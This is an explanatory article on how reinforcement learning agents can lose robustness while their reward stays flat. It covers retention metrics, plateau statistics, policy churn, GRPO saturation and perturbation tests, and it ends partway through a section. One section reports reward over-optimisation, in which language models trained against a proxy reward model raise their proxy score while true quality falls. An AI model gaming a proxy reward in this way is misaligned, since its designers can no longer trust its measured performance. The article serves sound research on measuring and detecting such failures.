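# Detecting loss of robustness in reinforcement learning agents after reward has plateaued

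## What does it mean for reward to plateau while robustness changes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use the method to train game players and robot controllers, and more recently language models that solve problems and operate software tools. They usually judge progress by the reward, which measures behaviour only under the conditions of training. Training often continues long after the reward stops rising. During that time the agent may appear to have finished learning but still be changing, and may be getting better or worse at coping with conditions that training never included.

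### A walking robot

*Walker2D*, a standard test problem in the widely used Gymnasium software library, illustrates most of the vocabulary. It is a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world, with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs, two feet and six motorised joints. At every time step, the agent receives 17 numbers that describe the body's position and speed, then sets the torque at each of the six joints to a value between −1 and 1. The environment is everything else: the body, the floor, gravity and the rule that assigns reward.

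The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that turns the 17 numbers into a probability distribution over torques. Training changes the network's weights. An *episode* is one attempt at walking, which starts with the robot upright and ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps (8 seconds of simulated time).

At each step the robot earns 1 point for still being up, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. The *return* is the total over the episode. A robot that walks at 3 metres per second for all 1,000 steps therefore earns just under 4,000. (So does one that runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 800 steps, which already suggests how a single score can hide a difference that matters.)

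During training, researchers periodically run the current policy for a few episodes and plot its average return on a graph called the *learning curve*. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each point on the curves for simulated robots comes from 10 episodes in each of five training runs, with a new point every 20,000 steps. The five runs differ in their random seed, the number that determines all the random draws, such as the network's initial weights. Changing only the seed can produce quite different walking policies. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved at one moment of training, and researchers can run new tests on it long after the run has ended.

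### Scoring a policy when something changes

Write $\pi$ for a policy and $E$ for an environment. The expected return is

$$J(\pi,E)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the episodes that could happen. Any real evaluation only estimates it, from a limited number of episodes. If $E_0$ is the unchanged training environment, $J(\pi,E_0)$ is the *nominal return*. Make gravity stronger, call the result $E'$, and $J(\pi,E')$ is the return under that change.

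Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as $J(\pi;P,r)$ in *RobustRLlib*, a library for comparing robust training methods. This notation separates the physics $P$ from the scoring rule $r$, so a tester can change the physics without changing the scoring, and both returns stay on the same scale. They sort changes by what is altered: the dynamics, the observations, the actions, the reward, the timing, or the appearance and goal of the task. Any such difference between training and testing is a *distribution shift*.

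*Robustness* is how much of its performance a fixed policy keeps under a shift. Where returns are positive, the simplest measure is *retention*:

$$\text{retention}(\pi,E')=\frac{J(\pi,E')}{J(\pi,E_0)}.$$

A walker that gets a reward of 4,000 normally and 3,000 under stronger gravity has a retention of 0.75. Some papers report the percentage drop instead (25% here). *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) does this for changes in body mass and for noise in actions and observations. Either number applies only to the change tested, so calling a policy "robust" means very little unless the change is named. For example, Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a robot from camera images, on the task of inserting a mouse battery. Its retention was 0.95 under their largest change in gravity and 0.33 under their heaviest image blur.

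Retention also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A Walker2D policy that stands still collects about 1,000 points, and if it can also stand in stronger gravity, its retention is 1.00. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the policies trained in the two most damaged simulators stood and followed no command, so they never fell. Reports should therefore always give both returns next to the ratio.

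One can also fix an acceptable loss and ask how large a change the policy can tolerate. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this for errors in an agent's observations, computing the largest deviation at which the policy's value is guaranteed to stay above a chosen threshold.

When the change is a new task and not a disturbance, researchers more often use the *generalisation gap*:

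$$\text{gap}(\pi)=J(\pi,E_{\text{train}})-J(\pi,E_{\text{test}}),$$

where $E_{\text{train}}$ is the collection of training tasks and $E_{\text{test}}$ a collection that includes tasks the agent hasn't practised. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a warning about this measure much like the one about standing still: a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The survey's recommendation is to use the gap alongside test performance and not in its place.

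### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the action probabilities are. For a list of separate actions it is

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

Take an agent with only two actions, left and right. If it picks each half the time, the entropy is 1 bit. At 90% left and 10% right it is 0.47 bits, at 99% and 1% it is 0.08, and if the agent always goes left it is zero. (For continuous actions such as torques, the analogous formula measures the width of the distribution and can go below zero.)

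An agent that has found a good action should pick it more often, so low entropy alone does not indicate damage. *Long-MDR* (2026), which studies language-model agents on long research tasks, reports that entropy falls naturally as the policy improves. The warning sign was a sharp drop in entropy while reward was still below the level it could eventually reach. After that drop, the agent mostly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours.

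### Robustness is not flexibility

A walker that keeps walking when gravity changes is robust. *Flexibility* is how well the agent changes its behaviour when the goal or the environment changes, for example when the track runs backwards and the robot has to do something different.

A policy can adapt with its weights fixed. If it has memory, it may detect within an episode that the floor is slippery and shorten its stride. The zero-shot tests in the 2021 survey allow this, but not learning from one test episode to the next. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating zero-shot testing from transfer learning and meta-learning, where the agent gets several episodes to adjust to the new setting.

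The other route is further training, which depends on *plasticity*, the network's remaining ability to learn from new data. A checkpoint could pass every gravity test and still be hard to retrain. Plasticity can also decline before reward plateaus. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training.

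### When is a curve flat?

People usually judge a plateau by eye. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, takes the common view that a run that climbs and then levels off at a sensible accuracy has succeeded, and that training it further mostly wastes budget. It distinguishes such a "saturated" run from a "stalled" one, where the model's repeated attempts at a problem all come out the same, leaving nothing to learn from. This is sensible advice about the budget, but whether the extra training also reduces robustness is a separate question, which we can't pose properly until we define "flat".

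The definition of a reward plateau needs a margin and a window. The margin is the largest change in nominal return that one is willing to ignore, say 200 points on a return of 4,000. The window is the stretch of training over which the return must stay within that margin. Without a stated window, slow progress can be mistaken for a plateau. A return that rises by 40 points per million steps stays within the margin for 5 million steps but gains 400 points over 10 million.

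Noise is the larger problem. Suppose a walker's returns have a standard deviation of 800 across episodes (an invented but plausible figure), and each checkpoint gets 10 episodes. Each checkpoint's average return then has a standard error of about 250, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 360. A 95% interval for that difference extends roughly 700 points either way, so two checkpoints could both score 4,000 even though the later policy is really 500 points worse. You would need about 123 episodes per checkpoint to fit the interval within the 200-point margin if the measured difference were exactly zero, and more otherwise.

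A single evaluation can make a policy look better or worse than it is. *NFQ2.0* (2025) revisits cart-pole, the classic problem of swinging up a pole on a moving cart and balancing it. One policy did well in its single evaluation during training but let the pole fall in several repeat evaluations. Some apparent periods of poor performance in the learning curve turned out to be due to unlucky starting positions.

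Even a well-measured plateau describes only an average. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared two language-model agents trained with different lengths of supervision. On a set of command-line tasks, the first had 111 successes and the second had 110, but the second did better than the first on 11 tasks and worse on 13.

### Four things that can happen next

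Suppose training continues after a run's reward reaches a peak or an apparent plateau. The invented numbers below compare an earlier and a later checkpoint of one walker.

| Pattern | Nominal return | Return in stronger gravity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden decline | 4,000 → 4,000 | 3,200 → 2,200 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
| Robustness falls while return still rises | 4,000 → 4,800 | 3,200 → 2,640 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
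| Visible collapse | 4,000 → 1,000 | 3,200 → 1,000 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Robustness improves on a flat return | 4,000 → 4,000 | 3,200 → 3,600 | 0.80 → 0.90 |

In the collapse row the robot has stopped walking and just stands there, hence the perfect retention.

*Hidden decline* is the worrying case because the learning curve shows no sign of it. It is easy to confuse with the adjacent case in the table, where the return is still climbing and the agent may simply be trading safety margin for reward. Gábrisch and Megyeri, in *Learning to Run a Marathon* (2025), describe something close to this trade. They trained simulated walkers with a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, saved 20 checkpoints from each of 10 runs, and then, for one training algorithm, let the walkers go on until they fell. Speed, and with it reward, tended to rise during training, while the distance covered before a fall often got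 worse towards the end. For Walker2D, the final checkpoints had a median speed of 5.16, against 2.59 for the checkpoints that stayed up for the most steps. Picking the best of 20 noisy measurements tends to overstate its stability, so some of the apparent loss may be due to chance, but it would be surprising if chance favoured such slow walkers.

*Visible collapse* is easier to catch because it shows in the ordinary score, as it did in *NFQ2.0*, where the policies eventually got noticeably worse in all five runs. Hidden changes can still come before it. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes a cyber-security agent whose policy entropy shrank rapidly while its return was still improving. The return later collapsed and never recovered.

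Extra training can also improve an agent in ways the reward doesn't show. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a case close to this. Over the last 150 of 1,000 training steps, the reward had no upward trend, yet the share of questions in one category solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 0.78 to 0.81. However, this pass rate wasn't measured under changed conditions. Each reward reading also came from only two problems with eight attempts apiece, so noise could easily have hidden a real upward trend.

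### What would count as evidence of hidden decline

Hidden decline is a change over time, so showing it requires several checkpoints from the same run. A weak final policy isn't enough, and neither is a comparison between different policies. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, policies from three rebuilt simulators had higher training returns (between 3.79 and 5.13) than one from the original simulator (2.07). In a separate physics test, they fell in every episode, while the original's policy fell in 10%. Training return was a badly misleading guide to performance in that test, but the comparison was between policies from different simulators and doesn't show any policy getting worse over time.

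Each checkpoint also needs two scores, one in the nominal environment and one under the changed condition. Many careful robustness studies can't show how robustness changes during a plateau because they test only the end of training. Chen and colleagues freeze each final policy before testing it. The noise and body-mass tests in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also use policies saved after a million steps, when training ended. For *CycleRL* (2026), a study of a self-balancing bicycle, researchers trained with 10 seeds and saw the reward level off after about 1,000 rounds of training. They then ran 10,000 trials with varied speeds, degraded sensors and rough ground, which measure how robust the controller is but can't show whether it was more robust when the reward first leveled off.

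Several random seeds are also necessary. A thousand test episodes with one walker measure that walker's score precisely, but they don't show whether a second training run would have declined at all.

Finally, to establish a plateau, the data have to rule out any change in nominal reward larger than the stated margin, over the same window in which robustness fell. A non-significant difference between two nominal scores is not enough, since ten noisy episodes per checkpoint will produce one almost regardless of whether reward changed. Without a stricter test, reward may have fallen along with robustness without the evaluation detecting it, or it may have still been slowly rising as the agent traded robustness for reward.

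## Why can reward stay flat while robustness falls?

A run can pass that stricter test and still lose robustness if the average return is insensitive to whatever the agent is losing and something keeps changing the policy after the return has stopped rising. The first condition is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the second is more complicated because several of the processes that keep changing the policy don't push it in any particular direction.

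### Rare situations barely count

In an expected return, each situation counts in proportion to how often the policy gets into it. The *performance difference lemma* makes this exact. Write $\pi$ for the earlier policy, $\pi'$ for the later one, and *state* for the agent's full situation at one moment (for a walker, the positions and speeds of its body parts). For episodes of $T$ steps, the version in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) amounts to

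$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s} d_t^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\big(\pi'_t(a\mid s)-\pi_t(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_t^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

Here $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the earlier policy is in state $s$ at step $t$. The term in brackets is the change in how often the agent picks action $a$ in that state. $Q_t^{\pi'}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from that step onward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the later policy.

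To see why this holds, suppose the earlier policy controls the first part of an episode and the later policy takes over at some step. Moving the takeover one step earlier changes the expected return by one term of the outer sum. Moving it from the end of the episode to the start changes the expected return from $J(\pi)$ to $J(\pi')$, so the difference between them is the sum of all the terms.

If the earlier policy never visits a state, that state has zero weight, and a change of behaviour there does not affect the return. This assumes that the agent still behaves as before in the states it does visit. Otherwise it may start to enter the unvisited states, and $Q$ includes any resulting loss of reward. The lemma also has a reversed form, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives for discounted rewards, where the weights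 are the *later* policy's visits. In that form, forgetting how to act in states the later policy no longer visits does not reduce the return. For example, a walker that has stopped stumbling could lose its ability to recover from a stumble without losing any reward.

Now suppose an agent has to follow a path to a goal, and always gets there unless something knocks it off the path, which happens in 1 of 1,000 episodes. At the earlier checkpoint it recovers from 90% of knocks, and at the later one from 10%. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In the off-path state, the probability of the right corrective action has fallen by 0.8. That action is worth 1 and the alternatives are worth 0, so the change in return is

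$$0.001\times(0.1-0.9)\times 1=-0.0008.$$

Nominal success moves from 0.9999 to 0.9991. You would need thousands of episodes per checkpoint to tell these apart, even though the agent has lost most of its ability to recover. The loss becomes obvious only where knocks are more common:

| Episodes with a knock | Success at earlier checkpoint | Success at later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9991 |
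| 1 in 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Researchers have long known about this weakness of average return. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) wrote that expected return is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They were concerned that an algorithm could take impractically long to improve in such states, but expected return is just as insensitive when the agent gets worse there. They proposed letting the agent start from a wider spread of states and measuring its average return from those states.

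A policy that performs well on its usual path can fail often just off it. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents on four simulated robots and started each one partway along the successful runs of the others. A competent controller should cope with these starting points, since another agent continued from them without falling. Walker2D agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, never failed when they resumed from their own states, but they failed from 70.1% of the states that other PPO agents had reached. For Humanoid, a more complicated two-legged robot, the failure rates were 3.9% and 81.6%. The agents kept their balance by holding particular postures, and one agent's posture was unfamiliar to another.

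The effect depends heavily on the robot's body. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, PPO agents failed from only 3.5% of each other's states. All of these agents had finished training, so we can't tell from the experiment whether any of them had once been better at recovering. But the results do show that this ability could decline substantially without lowering nominal return.

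### Rewards with a ceiling

Many rewards have a maximum. A language model training on maths problems typically gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so once it answers every problem correctly, it gets the same reward whether its reasoning is sound or barely leads to the right answer.

A ceiling can also remove the signal for learning. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this kind of training, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the *group-relative advantage*

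$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets about +0.54 and each wrong one about −1.62. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the formula then reads 0/0, which software treats as zero.) Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call this *reward saturation*. The signal also vanishes when all eight attempts are wrong.

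Saturation sets in before the model is perfect. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time will get all eight attempts right in 92% of groups of eight. If the model gets worse at that problem, failures appear in the group and the advantages become nonzero again, which partly corrects the decline. But this correction applies only to what the reward checks. If the model can no longer solve the same problem with a distracting sentence added, and training never includes that sentence, nothing corrects the failure.

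Yang and colleagues also ran GRPO on about 4,300 maths problems, chosen because the starting model had solved each in all eight attempts. The average score of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, rose from 35.8 to 38.7 across eight benchmarks, while its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 38.9 to 31.3. Training must still have provided some signal, presumably because the model sometimes failed problems it had solved eight times. The GPQA drop amounts to 15 of 198 questions, reported without error bars, and a smaller model in the same experiment lost less than 2 points. The result is therefore weak evidence of damage, but better evidence that a model can keep changing when it trains only on problems where its score started at the maximum.

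### Gains and losses that cancel

An average can also stay flat because changes in opposite directions cancel. The two command-line agents mentioned earlier had almost equal totals, but across the 24 tasks where their results differed, the second agent gained 18 successes and lost 19. Successes rose from 3 to 7 in eight attempts on a task that required repairing a failed Fortran build, and fell from 7 to 3 on one involving the version-control tool git.

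One agent had learned to imitate up to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of each example run, and the other up to about 16,000. Both made the same number of passes through the training data, and neither used reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore illustrates how cancellation works but is not evidence about what happens during a plateau. It is also noisy. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* treats a difference of one or two successes in eight attempts as sampling noise, and only 2 of the 24 changes (the Fortran and git tasks) are larger than that.

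But the agents seemed to behave differently. The second agent's successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction, compared with 10.8 for the first. On a web-scraping task, the second agent often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting issue, and then got stuck making repeated corrections or broke the script.

### Noisy updates and policy churn

None of this explains why robustness should fall. For that, something has to keep changing the policy in ways that the return doesn't correct.

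The most ordinary possible explanation is noise. Each update uses a small random sample of experience, so the network's weights keep moving even when the average update is close to zero. If the updates were independent, the weights' typical distance from their starting point would grow with the square root of the number of updates, so 10,000 updates would move them about 100 times as far as one. Training tends to correct changes that lower nominal return, because the agent experiences their consequences, but it doesn't correct changes that affect only states the agent doesn't visit.

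It may seem odd that an update based on one state should alter behaviour in another. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, however, and Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, work out the approximate result. For a policy with weights $\phi$ that outputs a single action, an update on state $s$ changes the action in another state $\bar s$ by about

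$$\Delta\pi(\bar s)\approx\alpha\,\nabla_\phi\pi(\bar s)^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi\pi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The last factor is the direction in which the action at $s$ should change to increase its estimated value. The product of the two gradients before it measures how far the actions in the two states depend on the same weights. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, this product would be zero and $\bar s$ would be unaffected.

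Such side effects are large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate a value for every action and normally take the one with the highest estimate (the greedy action). With a standard algorithm on Atari video games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners they surveyed was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. Late in training, when performance no longer changed, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

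They then tried to find the cause. Churn stayed high when the agent trained on a fixed distribution of data, and also when it learned from fixed targets instead of its own changing estimates. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Their best explanation is a combination of noisy updates and a network in which any update can affect every state.

Churn is mostly back-and-forth movement, so those percentages don't prove that agents decay on a plateau. At 10% per update, 10 million updates would change the greedy action a million times in the average state, and the agents still played well. Schaul and colleagues suggest that many of these changes stay within a *null space*, a set of policies with the same value in all states. In Pong, for example, it often doesn't matter which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Churn can also be useful, since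 it makes the agent try different actions. When the researchers removed both churn and deliberate random actions from the agent's behaviour during training, performance collapsed in most games.

The condition "in all states" matters here. Two policies can have the same nominal return and very different values in states that neither visits, so a flat learning curve doesn't prove that the changes were harmless. But nor do the churn measurements show that they were harmful, as they come from states in the agent's own stored experience. (Equal-return policies can also differ in how much damage one further update would do, which is a matter for measurements on the policy itself.)

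Tang and Berseth argue that errors from churn can build up, because unintended changes in the value estimates distort the next policy update, and the changed policy then distorts the next value estimates. Their method for limiting churn improved learning in a range of simulated tasks, which supports the idea that churn is harmful. However, they measured the harm in ordinary return, so churn seems to explain slow learning or visible collapse better than a loss of robustness while reward stays flat.

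An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests what extra noise does after saturation. When all eight attempts at a problem were correct, they added a few imaginary zero rewards to the group before computing the advantages, so that every real attempt got the same positive push. Equal pushes approximately cancel when averaged over all the answers the model might give, leaving mostly noise. With two imaginary zeros, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 35.8 before training to 32.9. With three, it was 35.9. The smaller model's score improved in both cases.

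Noise alone should therefore make robustness drift. The drift may tend downward in an agent with good recovery skills, because random changes can reduce those skills more than they can improve them. An agent that recovers from 90% of knocks can lose 90 percentage points but gain only 10. This argument is plausible if training built up those skills and then stopped maintaining them, but it gives no reason to expect a decline in an agent that was never robust.

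### Narrowing experience

Training maintains a skill only if the agent keeps practising it. Early in training, a walking agent might stumble in one episode out of five. If it later stumbles in one out of 1,000, it gets 1/200 as much practice per episode at recovering.

Kakade and Langford constructed a two-state example in which this feedback becomes extreme. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in the first state and 20% in the second. As it learns, it becomes more likely to stay in the first state, so it visits the second less often and learns more slowly there. The share of time it spends in the second state falls as low as one in 10 million, while average reward barely changes. The policy could still improve, but the agent almost never gets the experience it needs to improve it.

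This example shows neglect without forgetting, because Kakade and Langford stored the policy as a table and behaviour in the neglected state stayed fixed. In a neural network, any update made for other states could change that behaviour. Narrow experience and churn together give more reason to expect decline than either does alone, because updates keep altering the recovery behaviour and the agent rarely enters the situations that would reveal the mistake.

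Schaul and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that gives some indirect evidence for the combination. Researchers copied a high-performing policy and kept training the copy on data that the original had generated. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed. It never experienced the consequences of its own new errors, so it couldn't correct them. An agent on a plateau is in a similar position in the states it has stopped visiting, although the damage there wouldn't lower its nominal return.

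During training, Lan and colleagues sometimes reset the agent to states from its own older runs. For SAC (soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm), this cut the failure rate on other agents' states to less than a third in most settings, without reducing ordinary performance. This result would fit a decline through lack of practice, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the ordinary agents had never learned to recover from those states.

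### Falling entropy

Suppose two routes to a goal earn the same reward, and an agent starts out using each half the time. If the probability of the first route drifts by chance to 0.99, the agent takes the second only about once in 100 episodes, so it has little opportunity to restore the balance. Policy entropy has fallen almost to zero, but the return is the same.

The main prediction is a loss of flexibility. If the first route is later blocked, the agent with even odds will find the second in a few attempts, while the other will need about 100 on average. Lower entropy could either increase or reduce the robustness of a fixed policy. It makes the agent less likely to have an alternative available, but it also removes random actions that might tip a walker over.

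In the relay tests, SAC agents generally did best. On Walker2D, they failed from 26.9% of each other's states, compared with 70.1% for PPO agents. SAC gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy entropy high, and Lan and colleagues think this probably explains the advantage, because the bonus encourages exploration. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and even the SAC agents had settled into a small set of successful movements. The comparison suggests that high entropy may help robustness, but it is not evidence about whether a drop in entropy during a plateau reduces robustness.

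### Speed at the cost of safety margin

Unlike noise, a reward for speed has a direction. Take a Walker2D robot that walks at 3 metres per second and so collects about 4 points per step. If it speeds up to 3.2 metres per second and as a result falls halfway through 2% of its episodes, its average return rises from 4,000 to

$$4.2\times(0.98\times1000+0.02\times500)=4158.$$

The faster gait would still earn as much reward on average as the slower one even if the robot fell halfway through 9.5% of episodes. A gait that sometimes fails on a level floor is likely to fail more often when something pushes the robot, so training has reduced robustness in exchange for reward.

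This process predicts a decline in robustness, but it also predicts a rising return, which Gábrisch and Megyeri saw in their marathon walkers. In its pure form, then, it doesn't explain a decline hidden by flat reward. A small gain can still look flat. The 158-point gain here falls inside the 200-point margin used earlier, so an evaluation would correctly report a plateau. A time limit makes the exchange more attractive, because falls that would have happened after step 1,000 don't reduce the return.

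### When the reward itself is wrong

In all of these cases, the reward accurately measures how well the agent does under training conditions. (Agents can also earn full reward while pursuing an unintended goal, which shows up only on unfamiliar tasks.) *Reward over-optimisation* is a different problem, in which the reward stops tracking what the designers want even under training conditions.

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. To have a known standard, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As a language model trained against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose, peaked and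 then fell.

A more recent result may be of the same kind. Yang and colleagues added a second reward to the one for correct answers, in which another language model graded how distinctive each solution was. Qwen3-4B's average score was 35.1, compared with 38.7 with the correctness reward alone. On one set of competition problems, its score fell from 32.0 to 13.4. Training seems to have favored distinctiveness at the expense of correctness, though one would need to see the distinctiveness grades rising to be confident of that. Adding a ready-made reward model's score to the correctness reward instead raised the average to 40.2, so an imperfect extra reward isn't always harmful.

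Researchers can distinguish over-optimisation from hidden decline by grading ordinary episodes from the earlier and later checkpoints with a better measure of what the designers wanted. If the later episodes are worse, the reward was wrong. If they are equally good and the later policy does worse only under changed conditions, the policy has lost robustness.

The fast walker's reward presumably penalizes falls less than its designers would want, so one could call the problem either a badly weighted reward or a lack of robustness. To tell which it is, one would have to count the walker's falls on the ordinary floor as well as test it under stronger gravity.

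## How do perturbation tests measure robustness?

A walker can lose most of its ability to recover from a knock without losing much nominal return, because knocks are rare in training. A *perturbation test* checks for this loss by disturbing a saved policy in a controlled way and measuring how much of its return is left. The test takes little code, but the result depends heavily on what the tester disturbs, how strongly, and how they summarise the scores.

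### Running the test

The tester first freezes the checkpoint's weights and anything else that updates during training. Many agents, for example, rescale their observations using a running average, and if that average keeps updating, the agent will partly adapt to the noise during the test. The tester also has to choose whether the policy samples its actions, as in training, or always takes the most likely one, and keep that choice the same for every checkpoint.

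Next comes the choice of what to disturb. For Walker2D, the usual options are:

- **Observations:** add random noise to the 17 numbers the agent receives. The reward still depends on what the body really does.
- **Actions:** add noise or a constant error to the torques.
- **Delays:** give the agent an old observation. Each Walker2D step lasts 8 milliseconds, so a delay of three steps is 24 milliseconds.
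- **Physical parameters:** change the gravity, friction, body mass or leg length before the episode starts.
- **Pushes:** apply a sudden force to the body partway through.

(One can also add noise to the network's weights, but that is a measurement on the policy itself.)

How long a disturbance lasts can matter as much as its size. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, tested four kinds of trained controller on cart-pole. When a constant force began near the start of the episode and stayed on, the PPO controller's score held up only for forces up to 5 newtons. The controllers could withstand much larger forces that lasted only two steps, and one of those tests used 110 newtons. Even very large observation errors had no effect on any controller when they lasted two steps.

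The tester then varies the strength of the disturbance from zero to the point where the agent fails. If the range is too mild, every policy looks robust, and if it is too harsh, every policy fails. Glossop set the ranges by hand to avoid both problems.

At each strength, the tester should run the checkpoints in matched pairs of episodes. Both checkpoints get the same starting position, the same noise and the same pushes at the same moments, which is easy to arrange by giving the simulator the same random seed. An unlucky episode is then unlucky for both, and much of the luck cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If each checkpoint's returns have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the paired returns have correlation $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

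$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 800 and 10 episodes per checkpoint, the standard error was about 360. A correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 160 and cuts the number of episodes needed to fit the interval within the 200-point margin from 123 to 25. The correlation may be much lower in practice, because two walkers that start identically soon end up in different positions. Using separate random number generators for the disturbances and the policy's random actions also helps, because an extra draw for one then doesn't change the other.

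Finally, the tester plots average return against perturbation strength. The return at zero strength is the nominal return, so the plot also shows whether the checkpoints are still on a plateau.

The plotted score should penalise failure. Glossop averaged each controller's score over the number of steps it survived, and under some strong disturbances SAC scored better than the other controllers because it failed quickly. A controller that drops the pole after 10 steps has less time to worsen its average than one that struggles for all 250. Plotting the failure rate as well would distinguish the two cases.

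### Turning the curve into a number

Suppose a tester pushes two invented walkers and averages 100 episodes at each strength:

| Push (newtons) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Policy B | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 600 |

Policy A walks well under moderate pushes but stops and stands still under the strongest ones. Policy B slows steadily as the pushes get stronger and falls at 200 newtons.

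The simplest summary is retention at one perturbation strength. At 100 newtons, retention is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B, so A looks more robust.

The *area under the curve* uses the whole sweep. Dividing it by the width of the sweep turns it into an average return:

$$\frac{1}{\eta_{\max}}\int_0^{\eta_{\max}} J(\pi,E_\eta)\,d\eta,$$

where $E_\eta$ is the environment with a disturbance of strength $\eta$. If we join the points with straight lines, this gives 2,775 for A and 2,975 for B, so now B looks better. But if the sweep had stopped at 100 newtons, A would have won by 3,800 to 3,600. The area treats every strength in the sweep as equally important, so the choice of range is effectively a judgement about which pushes matter.

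The *worst case* is the lowest average return at any tested strength. It is 1,000 for A and 600 for B, so A is ahead again, but only because it can stand still. The test covers only five strengths of one kind of push, and a push from a different direction could produce a lower average return.

The *lowest-tenth average* looks at the bad episodes. If $G$ is the return of one episode and $Q_{0.1}$ is the value that 10% of episodes fall at or below, it is

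$$\mathbb{E}\left[G \mid G\le Q_{0.1}\right].$$

Statisticians call the average score of the lowest-scoring tenth of episodes the *conditional value at risk*. Suppose that at 100 newtons, A scores 3,950 in 90 of its 100 episodes and falls early in the other 10, scoring 450. B scores 3,250 in 90 episodes and 2,750 in the other 10. These scores match the averages in the table, but the average of the lowest tenth is 450 for A and 2,750 for B.

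| Summary | Policy A | Policy B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at 100 newtons | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Average over the sweep | 2,775 | 2,975 | B |
| Worst tested strength | 1,000 | 600 | A |
| Lowest tenth at 100 newtons | 450 | 2,750 | B |

If B were the earlier checkpoint and A the later one, a tester could report either a decline or an improvement from the same data, depending on the summary used. The tester should therefore choose a summary that suits the agent's use before seeing the results. For a robot that must never fall near people, the lowest-tenth average is much more relevant than the area. It is also noisier, since 100 episodes provide only 10 values to average.

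### A low score with high robustness

Nominal return can be a poor predictor of any of these numbers. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five methods of training an agent with help from a hand-designed controller, called the expert. In one task, the agent flew a simulated aircraft around a circle, and an episode could end early in a crash. After a million training steps without disturbances, four methods scored between 9,291 and 9,651. The fifth, Residual SAC, scored 3,211, below the expert's 4,766.

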